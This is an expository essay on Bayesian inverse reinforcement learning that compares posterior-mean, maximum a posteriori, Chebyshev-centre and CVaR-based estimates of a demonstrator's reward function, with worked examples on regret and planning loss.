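The posterior mean gives more weight to reward functions with larger numbers. Suppose two reward functions are equally probable. Option A is better than option B by 1 under the first, and B is better by 3 under the second. On average B is better by 1, so the system picks B. If we divide the second reward function by 6, B is better by only 0.5 under it, and the system picks A. A person who chooses without error would make the same choices before and after this rescaling, so the prior alone determines which option the system picks.

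### What more data cannot correct

This problem does not go away with more data of the same kind. Suppose r and r′ give the same probability to every choice that the observer could ever see. Their likelihoods are then equal for every dataset, and

p(r | D) / p(r′ | D) = p(r) / p(r′).

When two reward functions assign the same probability to every observed choice, the ratio of their posterior probabilities equals the ratio of their prior probabilities, however many choices are observed. This applies to reward functions that differ only by potential shaping, in the rewards they assign to states the demonstrator cannot reach or, when choices are free of error, in scale.

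If the demonstrator cannot reach a state and the prior treats states independently, the posterior mean of that state's reward stays at the prior mean, however long we watch the demonstrator. That mean is 0 for a prior uniform from −1 to 1 and −0.5 for one uniform from −1 to 0. If a robot in a new environment must choose between this state and one known to be worth −0.2, it will choose the unknown state under the first prior and the known state under the second.

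A prior that links the rewards of neighboring states would let the estimate change, but only as far as the assumed link allows. To learn more about the state's reward, the observer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a comparison that includes the state.

### A uniform prior can favor some policies

A uniform prior over a box of rewards makes some policies more probable than others before any data arrive, even though it seems like the natural choice for an observer who knows nothing. Lazzati and Metelli show this with a small example.

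There are two states with two actions each. In the first state, one action stays and the other moves to the second state. In the second state, both actions stay. Each of the four rewards is uniform between −1 and 1, and the discount factor is close to 1, so only the long run matters. The four deterministic policies are not equally likely to be optimal. Staying in the first state is optimal only if the reward for staying is higher than both rewards available in the second state, which happens with probability 1/3. Each of the two policies that stay in the first state is therefore optimal with probability 1/6, and each of the two that leave is optimal with probability 1/3.

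This is arguably not a defect, since the second state offers two chances of a high reward and an observer could reasonably expect people to go there. Lazzati and Metelli's standard is that every deterministic policy should be equally probable when nothing is known. They prove that the uniform prior meets this standard on average if the transition probabilities are drawn uniformly at random, so the bias comes from the particular environment. Their standard is also partly arbitrary, because if a designer adds a second button that does the same thing as the first, the outcome of pressing either one becomes more probable.

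Lazzati and Metelli's replacement prior is uniform over all reward functions whose state values V and penalties A stay within set limits. V and A come from Lindner and colleagues' recipe, except that the next state's value is now discounted by γ. Converting values and penalties into rewards stretches volume by a factor that depends on the policy, so the limit on V varies by policy to cancel that factor. Every deterministic policy then gets the same volume. For noisy demonstrators, a similar construction gives equal volume to all policies that take every action with at least some minimum probability. The equality holds only in the environment Lazzati and Metelli built the prior for, and they give an example in which the same prior is biased in a second environment.

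The replacement set also includes rewards of much larger magnitude. Lazzati and Metelli choose limits that guarantee that it contains the whole box. With γ = 0.9, those limits are 19, and the reward for moving between the states in the two-state example can be as low as −380, compared with −1 in the box.

Such large rewards change what an observer learns from a demonstration. Suppose an observer sees the demonstrator take the first action in both states, which in the first state means staying. The demonstrator may have stayed because the second state is worse or because the move itself is terrible. Within the box, a single bad move can't outweigh a long future, so the second state must be worse. The average over the box gives the demonstrator's action a reward of 0.5 in the first state and 0 in the second. Under the replacement prior, a terrible move explains the choice equally well, and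 the two averages are equal. A system that could choose which state to stay in would therefore pick the first under the box prior but have no reason to pick either under the replacement prior.

### Three centroids in closed form

The replacement prior makes the average easy to compute. Lazzati and Metelli derive a formula for it under each of three behavior models. In the table, π(a|s) is the probability that the demonstrator takes action a in state s. The formulas omit a positive factor and an added constant, which don't affect the ranking of policies.

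| Behavior model | Assumption about the demonstrator | Centroid reward for action a in state s |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Always takes a best action | 1 for the demonstrator's action, 0 for the others; in unvisited states, 1 divided by the number of actions |
| Maximum causal entropy | Maximizes return plus a bonus for randomness | log π(a\|s) |
| Boltzmann | Takes actions with probabilities that grow exponentially with Q* | log of π(a\|s) divided by the probability of the most frequent action |

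The formulas for the two noisy models assume that the demonstrator visits every state. In all three cases, the prior on V is symmetric around zero, so V averages out of the posterior mean. The observed probabilities determine the rest of the mean if the demonstrator is noisy. If the demonstrator is optimal, the rest is the average penalty, which is the same for every action the demonstrator avoids.

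In an unvisited state, the centroid reward of an action is the prior probability that the optimal policy takes that action, given that the policy matches the demonstrator elsewhere. If all policies have equal weight, this probability is the entry in the table. Lazzati and Metelli also derive the result for unequal weights, but their printed theorem gives the probability that the policy does not take the action, which contradicts their proof. The weights do not affect the centroid reward in visited states.

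The two noisy models assign different rewards when the demonstrator is undecided. If a demonstrator takes one of two actions 80% of the time, the maximum causal entropy formula gives rewards of −0.22 and −1.61, and the Boltzmann formula gives 0 and −1.39. If the demonstrator is split evenly, the maximum causal entropy formula gives both actions −0.69, and the Boltzmann formula gives both 0. A system that plans with the maximum causal entropy centroid in a new environment will therefore tend to avoid states where the demonstrator was undecided.

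These estimates need no sampling and no knowledge of the transition probabilities. Suppose an optimal demonstrator visits 20 states, each appearing in at least 10% of recordings, and each recording has at least as many steps as the environment has states. Then, by Lazzati and Metelli's bound, 60 recordings are enough to recover the exact centroid with 95% probability.

But V, which carried all the information about where actions lead, has averaged out. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the demonstrator visits every state, planning on the optimal or the Boltzmann centroid repeats the demonstrator's preferred actions in any new environment, because those actions have the highest reward in every state. If someone swaps left and right on a joystick, the system will keep pushing it the same way and travel in the opposite direction. This policy still minimizes expected regret under the replacement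 prior, where the demonstrator may have wanted to push the joystick to the right for its own sake. Most people would find that prior implausible for a joystick.

The paper's simulations show similar behavior when the demonstrator visits only part of the environment. The demonstrator moves through a ten-by-ten grid, and the system then acts in a second grid where each directional action moves it the opposite way. Lazzati and Metelli compare planning on the centroid with a "mimic" policy, which matches as closely as possible how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. The two policies look alike because both lead the system to places where it can replay the demonstrator's actions. However, the mimic policy favors the states the demonstrator visited most, while the centroid treats all visited states equally.

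When an obstacle was in the way, the maximum causal entropy centroid led the system to settle for nearby visited states at a discount factor of 0.9 but to go around the obstacle at 0.99. A policy based on a randomly chosen feasible reward function bore little relation to the demonstration. In the noisy cases, the demonstrator left some states unvisited and the algorithm gave them a reward of about −14, so the system's tendency to return to visited states comes from that assigned reward, not from averaging. These comparisons show how the system behaves but not how much a person with a known reward function would lose.

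### When the mean contradicts the demonstrator

Choi and Kim objected in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011) that optimizing the posterior mean can lead to behavior that the demonstrator avoided. They proposed instead using the most probable reward function, usually called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate.

Their example has five states in a row. One action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns to the leftmost state. The true reward is 0.1 at the left end, 1 at the right end and 0 in between, so the first action is best everywhere. The observer knows the middle rewards, sees the demonstrator take the best action in every state, and must infer the two end rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. Even with a Gaussian prior centered on the true values, the posterior mean makes the second action optimal in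 the leftmost state. With a uniform prior, it makes the second action optimal in the two leftmost states. Under both priors, the most probable reward function makes the first action optimal everywhere.

If a move off either end leaves the agent in place, the demonstrator's policy is optimal exactly when the right-hand reward is at least 3.88 times the left-hand one. The feasible set is therefore a thin triangle covering 13% of the square of possible reward functions. Its centroid, about (0.09, 0.67), easily satisfies the condition. The posterior mean falls outside the triangle because the likelihood allows for mistakes, which leaves much of the probability on the other 87% of the square. The objection therefore applies to averaging under a noisy behavior model with little data, and it disappears if the observer assumes that the demonstrator never errs.

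More generally, the mean over a feasible set stays in the set if the set is convex. The set is convex for optimal demonstrators, error-free comparisons and demonstrators who fall short by at most t. In the last case, Jmax(r) is convex because it is a maximum of linear functions, so regret is also convex in r, and the set of rewards with regret at most t is convex. Choi and Kim also prove that optimal state values are convex.

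The two noisy models in the table also give convex sets if the observer knows the demonstrator's action probabilities exactly. Every feasible reward function is then the sum of a shaping term, which is linear in V, and a fixed multiple of the logarithm in the table. The average of two such functions has the same form. This is true even if the noise level is unknown, because the average of two positive multiples is also a positive multiple.

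Convexity fails in other cases. If the observer knows that the demonstrator falls short by at least some positive amount, the mean may be a reward function under which the demonstrator falls short by less than that. With a finite number of Boltzmann choices, the reward functions that make the observed actions reasonably likely need not form a convex set, because the gap between two values of Q* is a difference of two convex functions. For the same reason, a posterior based on demonstrations can have several separate peaks. The log-likelihood of noisy trajectory comparisons, however, is concave in r, so a Gaussian prior gives a posterior with a single peak.

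Even when the mean lies outside the set, the demonstrator's regret under the mean reward function is at most their average regret over the posterior, because regret is convex in r. For example, if the demonstrator could have obtained 2 more units of reward under the mean, their average regret over the posterior is at least 2.

Choosing the most probable reward function doesn't help when the prior is uniform and choices are error-free, because every member of the feasible set is then equally probable and the observer must still pick arbitrarily. The rule also ignores how much probability surrounds the peak. Ramachandran and Amir warned that when the posterior has several peaks, the highest one represents it less well than the mean. However, Choi and Kim later showed that several earlier algorithms amount to finding the most probable reward function under some prior and likelihood, and they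 can find a peak much faster than they can estimate the mean by sampling.

Their experiments give some support for choosing the most probable reward function over the mean. They report that it was consistently better in grid worlds of 576 and 1,024 cells, with less error in the learned reward weights and less value lost by acting on them. Their figures support this for the correct Gaussian prior, though the differences in weight error are small. With a uniform prior, the mean had the smaller weight error in all four settings where they computed both, for example 3.27 against 4.45, but the most probable reward function lost less value in three of the four. In a car race with a demonstrator who liked speed, the policy based on the mean took 33 steps to reach the goal, compared with 25 for the most probable reward function and 20 for the demonstrator.

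These results are consistent with the proof that the mean minimizes expected regret, because the proof assumes the right prior, the right likelihood and an exact mean. Here the demonstrators were optimal, but the likelihood allowed for mistakes, and the sampler was slow to converge.

### Recent methods

Newer methods mainly reduce the computation needed for the posterior. PolicyWalk repeatedly has to solve for an optimal policy as the reward function changes. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) introduces ValueWalk, which samples action values and computes the rewards from them, because this is much easier than computing action values from rewards.

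Other methods replace sampling with variational inference, which fits a simple distribution to the posterior by optimization. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) trains a neural network that outputs a mean and a variance for the reward of each state and action. The network learns from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops at once, with a separate likelihood for each. On small grids, MAVRL took about 5 seconds, compared with roughly 155 for sampling, and produced comparable or better policies.

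Baur and colleagues also tested a simpler method, training a separate reward model on each type of feedback and averaging the results. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores about 100, the averaged model scored 54.9 on a grid with a cliff and 59.9 on a simulated lunar landing. Learning from all the feedback jointly scored 100 and 93.5, respectively. Separately trained models can differ in scale and shaping, so their average is not a posterior mean. All of the feedback in these tests was simulated.

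The prior in this method is a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 for every reward, and a penalty pulls the estimates toward it. Bayes' rule would give the penalty a weight of 1, but Baur and colleagues tune this weight. They also tune the weight of another term, which keeps rewards and action values consistent, and report that performance is stable over a broad range of weights. The network's output is therefore an approximate posterior mean, and the prior's influence on it depends partly on tuning.

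Two other papers use the posterior to choose a policy and to decide which demonstration to request next. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) considers a policy that maximizes expected return under the final posterior, which is the same as planning with the posterior mean. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also allows a risk-averse criterion, which depends on more of the posterior than its mean.

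## How much worst-case error is saved, and at what average cost

An observer who reports the Chebyshev center c instead of the posterior mean m lowers the worst error over the feasible set F but raises the expected squared error. The price follows from the way the expected squared error of any estimate x splits:

E‖r − x‖² = V + ‖x − m‖².

Here V = E‖r − m‖² is the posterior variance, which no estimate can reduce. Reporting the center instead of the mean therefore raises the average squared error by exactly ‖c − m‖², the squared distance between the two estimates.

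For the earlier triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), w1 and w2 each have a variance of 1/18 under a uniform prior, so V = 1/9 ≈ 0.111. The Chebyshev center is 0.236 from the centroid, so choosing it adds 0.236² ≈ 0.056 to the average squared error.

| Estimate (w1, w2) | Worst error | Mean squared error | Root mean square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid (0.333, 0.333) | 0.745 | 0.111 | 0.333 |
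| Halfway point (0.417, 0.417) | 0.717 | 0.125 | 0.354 |
| Chebyshev center (0.5, 0.5) | 0.707 | 0.167 | 0.408 |

Moving from the centroid to the Chebyshev center lowers the worst error by 5% and raises the root mean square error by 22%. Moving halfway gives about three quarters of the reduction in worst error and adds a quarter as much mean squared error. Small moves away from the centroid add little mean squared error because the increase grows with the square of the distance.

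### The prior that makes the center the posterior mean

These averages assume that every point of the triangle is equally likely. The center does better if the true weights tend to lie near the far corners. In the extreme case, the weights are either (1, 0) or (0, 1), each with probability one half. The mean is then the Chebyshev center, (0.5, 0.5), and the variance equals the squared radius, R² = 0.5.

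The two-corner distribution is the least favorable prior, meaning that no distribution on the triangle gives the observer a larger expected squared error. Every point is within R of the center, so an observer who reports the center has an expected squared error of at most R² under any distribution, and one who reports the posterior mean does at least as well.

The same argument works for any bounded feasible set with Euclidean distance, because the center is always a weighted average of the members farthest from it. Hamze Bajgiran, Batlle and colleagues (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification of the 4th kind*, also prove the converse, that a distribution on F is least favorable only if all its probability lies on these farthest members and its mean is the center. In the triangle, only the two-corner distribution meets both conditions.

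*A Dimensionality Reduction Method for Finding Least Favorable Priors* (2022) notes that a least favorable prior is very hard to find in most statistical problems. Usually an imagined adversary has to choose the prior before any data arrive. Hamze Bajgiran and colleagues let the adversary choose after seeing the data, which reduces the problem to finding the smallest enclosing ball.

The drawback is that the prior behind the center changes as choices come in. Suppose the person in the example makes a fourth choice and takes one unit of feature 1 over one unit of feature 2, so that w1 ≥ w2. The remaining triangle has corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and its center is (0.5, 0). No single prior gives both this center and the earlier one, (0.5, 0.5). The earlier center is the mean only if all the probability lies on the edge w1 + w2 = 1, and it would stay on that edge after a Bayesian update,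 but (0.5, 0) is not on the edge. So an observer who reports the center after each choice isn't updating a fixed set of beliefs, even though the center is a posterior mean at each step.

The argument about R² also limits how far apart the two estimates can be. For any posterior on F,

V + ‖c − m‖² ≤ R².

The center's mean squared error therefore never exceeds R², whichever prior is correct. The center and the posterior mean can be nearly R apart only if the posterior variance is small, with most of the probability in a small region far from the center.

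### How large the gap can get

Under a uniform prior on a convex set in n dimensions, the centroid's worst error is at most 2n/(n + 1) times the radius. To derive this, let q be the member of F farthest from the centroid, and measure F along the line from the centroid to q. Call its width in that direction w. Since F fits inside a ball of radius R, w is at most 2R. By the Minkowski–Radon inequality, which Feldman (2026) proves in *Arranging convex bodies for maximum intersection volume*, the centroid is at least w/(n + 1) from either end. No member of F extends beyond q in this direction, so

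‖q − m‖ ≤ w − w/(n + 1) = n·w/(n + 1) ≤ 2nR/(n + 1).

The fraction 1/(n + 1) comes from cones, the shapes whose centroids lie closest to one end. In a cone, the volume of a thin slice at distance t from the tip is proportional to tⁿ⁻¹, so the centroid lies n/(n + 1) of the height from the tip and 1/(n + 1) from the base. Feldman shows that only cones reach this limit.

The factor 2n/(n + 1) is 1 in one dimension, where both estimates are the midpoint of an interval. It is 1.33 in two dimensions and 1.5 in three, and it approaches 2 as n grows. Any feasible reward function has a worst error of at most 2R, so when many rewards are unknown, the centroid's guarantee is only slightly better than the guarantee for an arbitrary feasible choice.

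A long, thin cone comes close to the limit. Suppose there are nine unknown weights and the feasible set is a cone of height 1 with a very narrow base. The larger one combination of weights is, the more tightly the choices restrict the other combinations. The centroid is 0.1 from the base, so its worst error, at the tip, is 0.9. The Chebyshev center is halfway up, with a worst error of 0.5. But only 0.2% of the cone's volume is in the half nearer the tip. Under a uniform prior, the root mean square error is 0.09 for the centroid and 0.41 for the Chebyshev center, and the centroid is closer to the truth in 96% of cases.

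At the other extreme, the two estimates coincide for sets that are symmetric about a point, such as boxes, balls and ellipsoids. Having many features doesn't by itself make the estimates differ much. If we extend the triangle to ten features, with non-negative weights that sum to at most 1, the worst error is 0.9491 for the centroid and 0.9487 for the center, and the mean squared errors differ by about 1%. An observer can therefore compute both estimates first and consider which criterion to use only if the estimates are far apart.

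### The case for the worst case

Lazzati and Metelli's robustness paper starts from an observer who has no distribution over F. If no prior is justified, a low average error under some prior doesn't guarantee a low error for the particular person whose reward function the system is estimating. The radius R bounds the center's error for every member of F, including that person's reward function, so the observer should report the center, along with R as a certificate.

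One of their simulations shows how such a certificate can be useful. A simulated person, Alice, assigns unknown values to three kinds of objects on a road, and six pieces of feedback restrict those values. The system must predict how much more return Alice gets from one driving policy than from another. This difference ranges from −0.62 to 1.02 across the feasible set, so the robust prediction is the midpoint, 0.20, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. The true difference is 0.39, so the actual error is 0.19. But the guarantee is too weak to establish which policy Alice prefers, and a user who sees it knows to ask her for more feedback.

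Even if no prior is justified, it doesn't follow that the observer should care only about minimizing the worst-case error. An observer who reports the center of the triangle gives the same answer as someone certain that the person values exactly one of the two features, which is a strange thing to be certain of. A defender can reply that the observer doesn't have to believe this, since the bound of 0.707 holds regardless. I think this reply succeeds, but it makes the case for the center depend on how much the user needs a bound.

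The certificate also holds only if F contains the true reward function. Lazzati and Metelli point out that a stricter behavior model shrinks F, and with it the radius, but is more likely to be wrong. The radius doesn't measure that risk, so a smaller radius isn't always better.

### The case for the average

The Chebyshev center depends only on the farthest members of F, so a person's choices may not change it. Suppose the vector of feature weights w has a length of at most 1, the bound that Larian and colleagues use, and the person has made fewer comparisons than there are features. Each comparison requires that a·w ≥ 0, where a is the difference between the chosen option and the rejected one. With fewer comparisons than features, some vector v of length 1 is perpendicular to every a, so both v and −v fit all the choices. They are 2 apart, so any ball that contains both has a radius of at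 least 1. The ball of radius 1 around zero contains every candidate, so the Chebyshev center is the zero reward function, as it was before the person chose anything.

With 50 features, an observer using the Chebyshev center could record 49 comparisons and still report that the person is indifferent to everything. The centroid moves after the first informative comparison. With two features, that comparison moves it 0.42 toward the chosen option, which lowers the mean squared error from 0.5 to 0.32 and raises the worst error only from 1 to 1.09.

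Critics of worst-case planning make a similar complaint about the behavior it produces. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) gives the examples of a robot that avoids an unfamiliar patch of red floor because it could be lava, and a self-driving car that never merges onto a busy highway.

The other main premise is that the worst-case observer also makes an unsupported assumption. In the example with 50 features, the radius of 1 comes entirely from the bound on the weights, which is the kind of hidden bias that worries Lazzati and Metelli in their centroid paper. On this argument, if both approaches go beyond the evidence, it is better to use an assumption that takes all the candidates into account.

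This objection weakens the claim that the worst-case criterion needs no assumptions, but it doesn't favor the posterior mean, because a uniform prior also needs a boundary. If the reward of an unreachable state can lie anywhere in some range, regardless of the other rewards, the Chebyshev center and the posterior mean under a uniform prior both put it at the midpoint. A Gaussian prior needs no hard boundary, but someone has to choose its mean and variance.

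The average also rests on a weak premise, that the prior describes something real. *Bayes estimator for multinomial parameters and Bhattacharyya distances* (2016) notes that every prior has its own best estimator, whereas the minimax criterion doesn't use prior probabilities. Hamze Bajgiran and colleagues describe Bayesian estimates as brittle because they can depend heavily on the choice of prior. Lazzati and Metelli treat their prior as a mathematical tool and say they don't assume the demonstrator's reward function was drawn from it. With such a prior, the estimate has the smallest average error over an imaginary population, but not necessarily over actual people.

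Evidence could settle part of this dispute. Brown and colleagues suggest learning a prior from previous tasks, and an observer with data on many similar people has good reason to report the mean. Without such data, the choice depends on whether one very large error would be worse than many moderate ones.

### Between the average and the worst case

Even an observer who wants to minimize worst-case error has to compromise somewhat when choices are noisy. If people make mistakes, every reward function gives the observed choices a nonzero probability, so the data rule none out and don't affect the worst-case error. Hamze Bajgiran and colleagues keep only the reward functions whose likelihood is at least a fixed fraction of the highest likelihood, and take the center of the smallest ball containing them.

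They illustrate this with a coin that lands heads four times in five tosses. A cutoff of 0 keeps every possible probability of heads, and the estimate is 0.5. A cutoff of 1 keeps only the best fit, 0.8. A cutoff of 0.1 keeps probabilities from 0.33 to 0.99, and the estimate is 0.66. The posterior mean under a uniform prior is 0.71. They set the cutoff by choosing how often the true value should fall inside the retained set, for example 95% of the time.

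Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a compromise between the mean and the worst case, computed from a posterior. At level α, it is the average over the worst 1 − α share of outcomes, so at α = 0.95 it averages the worst 5%. It equals the ordinary mean at α = 0 and approaches the worst case as α approaches 1. For the thin cone, we can choose the estimate with the smallest mean squared error in the worst 5% of cases.

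| Estimate | Distance from the base | Worst error | Root mean square error, all cases | Root mean square error, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Best for the worst 5% | 0.18 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Chebyshev center | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.50 |

The estimate with the lowest average error over the worst 5% of cases stays close to the centroid, because few of those cases are near the tip. The Chebyshev center does badly on this measure because it protects against a case so rare that it barely affects the average.

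Brown and colleagues apply CVaR to policies instead of reward estimates. Their method, usually called BROIL, chooses the policy π that maximizes

λ·E[J(π; r)] + (1 − λ)·CVaR_α[J(π; r)],

where the designer picks λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1, this is planning with the posterior mean. They prefer CVaR to the older "value at risk", which is only the threshold where the worst cases begin. Value at risk ignores how bad things get beyond that threshold, and optimizing a policy for it is NP-hard. With a finite sample of reward functions from the posterior, the BROIL policy is the solution of a linear program.

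CVaR is also closely related to the least favorable prior. By a standard duality result, the CVaR of a return is the lowest average return that an adversary can produce by reweighting the posterior, if no reward function's probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/(1 − α). A policy that maximizes CVaR is therefore also optimal for the mean reward function of the reweighted posterior. The limit on reweighting is a factor of 20 at α = 0.95, while a pure worst case has no limit.

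In the first of two case studies by Brown and colleagues, a factory must decide when to replace machine parts. Doing nothing is cheap on average but occasionally very expensive, especially as a machine ages. They drew 2,000 reward functions from a prior and set α = 0.99. The policy for the mean reward function never replaced any parts. The pure CVaR policy sometimes replaced them in the two middle stages and always did in the last. Intermediate values of λ removed much of the risk for a small loss in expected return.

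The other study used a grid with white and red cells and one demonstration that stayed on white. The demonstration didn't show how bad red was, and the system had to find its way from cells the demonstrator never visited. The policy for the mean reward function took a shortcut through red. The cautious policy's route depended on how performance was measured. With CVaR applied to the return itself, the policy still crossed one red cell, because white cells might be bad too. With CVaR applied to the return relative to the demonstrator's, it avoided red completely. So the designer has to choose how to measure performance as well as how cautious the policy should be.

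Brown and colleagues report that BROIL beat an older worst-case method and a risk-neutral one on both expected return and CVaR. But they scored all the methods on the posterior that BROIL optimizes, so the comparison doesn't test how the methods perform when that posterior is wrong.

Later work extended the idea to larger problems and other kinds of uncertainty. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) replaces the linear program with gradient-based training, which can handle continuous states and actions. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses CVaR with posteriors over both transition probabilities and rewards.

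The same trade-off appears in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models on a reward model fitted to people's judgments. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a cautious score for each response,

−β·log E[exp(−r/β)],

where β is the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting point. A large β gives the mean, and as β approaches 0 the score approaches the lowest reward the posterior allows. For a Gaussian posterior with mean μ and variance σ², the score is μ − σ²/(2β). Because the formula treats each response separately, the worst case for one response can come from a different reward function than the worst case for another. This is more pessimistic than assuming a single bad reward function throughout.

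Caution can also raise the average return. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) gives a three-option example where the option with the highest estimated reward also has the least certain estimate, and choosing it less often improves the average. This is consistent with the optimality of the posterior mean, because the highest raw estimate is often too high by luck, and a posterior mean with a suitable prior would already have lowered it.

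CVaR still relies on the posterior to determine which outcomes are rare. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) therefore combines it with a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions. In a navigation test, agents planned from a fixed dataset. An agent that applied CVaR to a single estimated model took a dangerous shortcut when the dataset had few observations of the hazardous cell. An agent with the same attitude to risk and a credal set avoided the shortcut throughout. The unknown in that test was the probability of a crash, but an observer who doubts a prior over reward functions could use a set of priors in the same way.

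## A good reward estimate can still give a bad decision

A system usually estimates a person's reward function to choose something for them. The estimate with the smallest worst-case error in reward may not lead to the choice with the smallest worst-case regret. In the triangle of possible weights, suppose the system must choose between s units of the reference good, worth s, and a bundle of one unit of each feature, worth w1 + w2. The person's earlier choices imply only that w1 + w2 lies between 0 and 1.

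If the system takes the bundle, its regret may be s, because the bundle may be worth nothing. If it takes the reference good, its regret may be 1 − s, because the bundle may be worth 1. A system that minimizes worst-case regret without randomizing therefore takes the bundle only when s < 1/2. A system that acts on the Euclidean Chebyshev center, (0.5, 0.5), values the bundle at 1 and takes it whenever s < 1. At s = 0.9, it risks a regret of 0.9, whereas taking the reference good would risk only 0.1.

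The table compares four rules for offers with s between 0 and 1. The average regret is calculated with the weights uniform over the triangle and every s equally likely.

| Rule | Takes the bundle when | Largest regret over all offers | Average regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the Chebyshev center | s < 1 | almost 1 | 0.083 |
| Act on the centroid | s < 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.028 |
| Act on the incenter | s < 0.586 | 0.586 | 0.031 |
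| Minimize worst-case regret | s < 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.042 |

The center does worst in both columns. It lies midway between (1, 0) and (0, 1) because those corners are the farthest apart, and this limits the error in w1 − w2. But the offer depends on w1 + w2, which is 1 at both corners and so also at the center. No candidate has a higher sum.

The center's error guarantee still holds here, but it is too loose to show which option is better. An error of 0.707 in the weights can change the value of the bundle by up to √2 × 0.707 = 1. At s = 0.9 the bundle is ahead by 0.1 under the center's weights, so it could be behind by as much as 0.9 under the true weights. In longer tasks, if no policy's estimated return is off by more than Hε, regret is at most 2Hε, because the estimate may be Hε too high for the chosen policy and Hε too low for the best one.

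The center does well on a different offer, a choice between s units of the reference good and one unit of feature 1 alone. The unknown value of feature 1, w1, ranges from 0 to 1. The center's estimate is 0.5, which leads to the same decision as minimax regret. The centroid's estimate is 0.333, and a system acting on it can lose up to 0.667 by rejecting feature 1.

### Centering the quantity that the decision depends on

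When there are two options, A and B, the decision depends only on the gap between their returns. Let m and M be the smallest and largest values of the return of A minus the return of B over the feasible set, and suppose m is negative and M is positive. Choosing A risks a regret of up to −m, and choosing B risks a regret of up to M. A is therefore safer when (m + M)/2 is positive.

That midpoint is the Chebyshev center of the interval from m to M. So an observer who wants to limit the worst regret should compute the center of the gap's range instead of the center of the set of reward functions. In the example, the gap ranges from −s to 1 − s, and its midpoint, 0.5 − s, is positive exactly when s < 1/2.

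One reward function can't always supply the right midpoint for every decision. In the triangle, w1, w2 and w1 + w2 each have a midpoint of 0.5, but two weights of 0.5 add up to 1, so no single reward function gives all three midpoints. When the feasible set is symmetric about a point, the midpoints are consistent and the center gives the minimax decision for any pair of options. The posterior mean minimizes expected regret whether or not the set is symmetric, because expected return is linear in the reward function.

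Lazzati and Metelli built an algorithm, Rob-ReL, that directly predicts how much more return the person gets from one policy than from another. It searches the feasible set for the reward functions that make this difference smallest and largest, then reports the midpoint of that range as the prediction and half its width as a guaranteed bound on the error.

Both searches are convex problems, since the difference in return is linear in the reward function and the feedback sets are convex. The algorithm starts from a reward function of zero and repeatedly takes a small step that lowers the difference in one search or raises it in the other. It also adjusts a penalty for each piece of feedback that the current reward function violates. The average over all the steps approximates the solution.

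Rob-ReL can work from recorded trajectories instead of exact policies. It estimates how often each policy visits each state and action, and it explores each demonstrator's environment to estimate the best possible performance there. Lazzati and Metelli prove that, with high probability, the prediction error exceeds the best possible guarantee by at most a chosen ε. The number of samples needed grows polynomially with the size of the task and with 1/ε.

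The proof requires a reward function that satisfies every piece of feedback with room to spare. No reward function can do this if a demonstrator is assumed to be exactly optimal, because nobody can do better than the optimum. The theorem therefore covers demonstrators with a positive allowance t for mistakes, but not those with t = 0.

The road example with Alice tests Rob-ReL by comparing a policy that always steers right with one that always steers left. The range of −0.62 to 1.02 is for Alice's return from steering right minus her return from steering left. Rob-ReL's midpoint is off by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward function could have given an error of 1.64, if it produced the value at one end of the range and the true reward function produced the value at the other.

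If the system used the midpoint to choose between the two policies for Alice, it would steer right, because the midpoint is positive. Steering right risks a regret of 0.62, compared with 1.02 for steering left, and has no regret under Alice's true values. An arbitrary feasible reward function could have led the system to steer left. Lazzati and Metelli used the exact policies and transition probabilities in this test, so the test illustrates the method but doesn't show how well the method works with limited data.

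### Planning loss

With more than two options there is no single gap to center. Lazzati and Metelli instead measure the distance between an estimate c and the true reward function r by the regret of acting on c. The planning loss is

L(c, r) = Jmax(r) − min J(π; r), over all policies π that are optimal for c.

The loss uses a minimum because, when several policies are tied under c, the system may pick the one that is worst for the person. A Chebyshev center under this loss is a reward function whose worst-case regret is as small as possible.

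Planning loss isn't a metric, meaning it doesn't satisfy all the mathematical rules for a distance. For a single decision between two actions, we can write a reward function as the pair of rewards it gives them.

- Different reward functions can be at distance zero. Acting on (0.5, 0) when (1, 0) is true costs nothing, because both favor the same action.
- The loss depends on which reward function is the estimate. Acting on (1, 0) when (0, 0.5) is true costs 0.5, but acting on (0, 0.5) when (1, 0) is true costs 1.
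- A detour can be shorter than the direct route. From (0, 1) to (1, 0) the loss is 1. From (0, 1) to (0.5, 0) it is 0.5, and from there to (1, 0) it is 0, for a total of 0.5.

Any feasible reward function has a worst-case error at most twice that of the Chebyshev center when error is measured by an ordinary distance, but the ratio can be infinite when error is measured by planning loss. Suppose a demonstrator acts optimally for H steps, each reward lies between 0 and 1, and the system will act in the same environment. A feasible reward function that makes the demonstrator's policy the only optimal one has zero planning loss, whichever feasible reward function is the true one. But the feasible set also contains the constant reward function, under which every policy is optimal. A system that acts on it may follow a policy that earns nothing where the demonstrator earns H.

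Lazzati and Metelli also show that the best reward function for planning can lie outside the feasible set. In their example, an agent chooses once among three actions, and only two reward functions fit the feedback.

| | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward function r | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Reward function r′ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A system that acts on r takes action 1 and loses 1 if r′ is true. Acting on r′ carries the same risk. Action 3 never loses more than 0.5, so the best estimate is any reward function that makes action 3 the unique best action, such as (0, 0, 1). This estimate is badly wrong about actions 1 and 2 and contradicts the feedback, but it leads to the safest decision.

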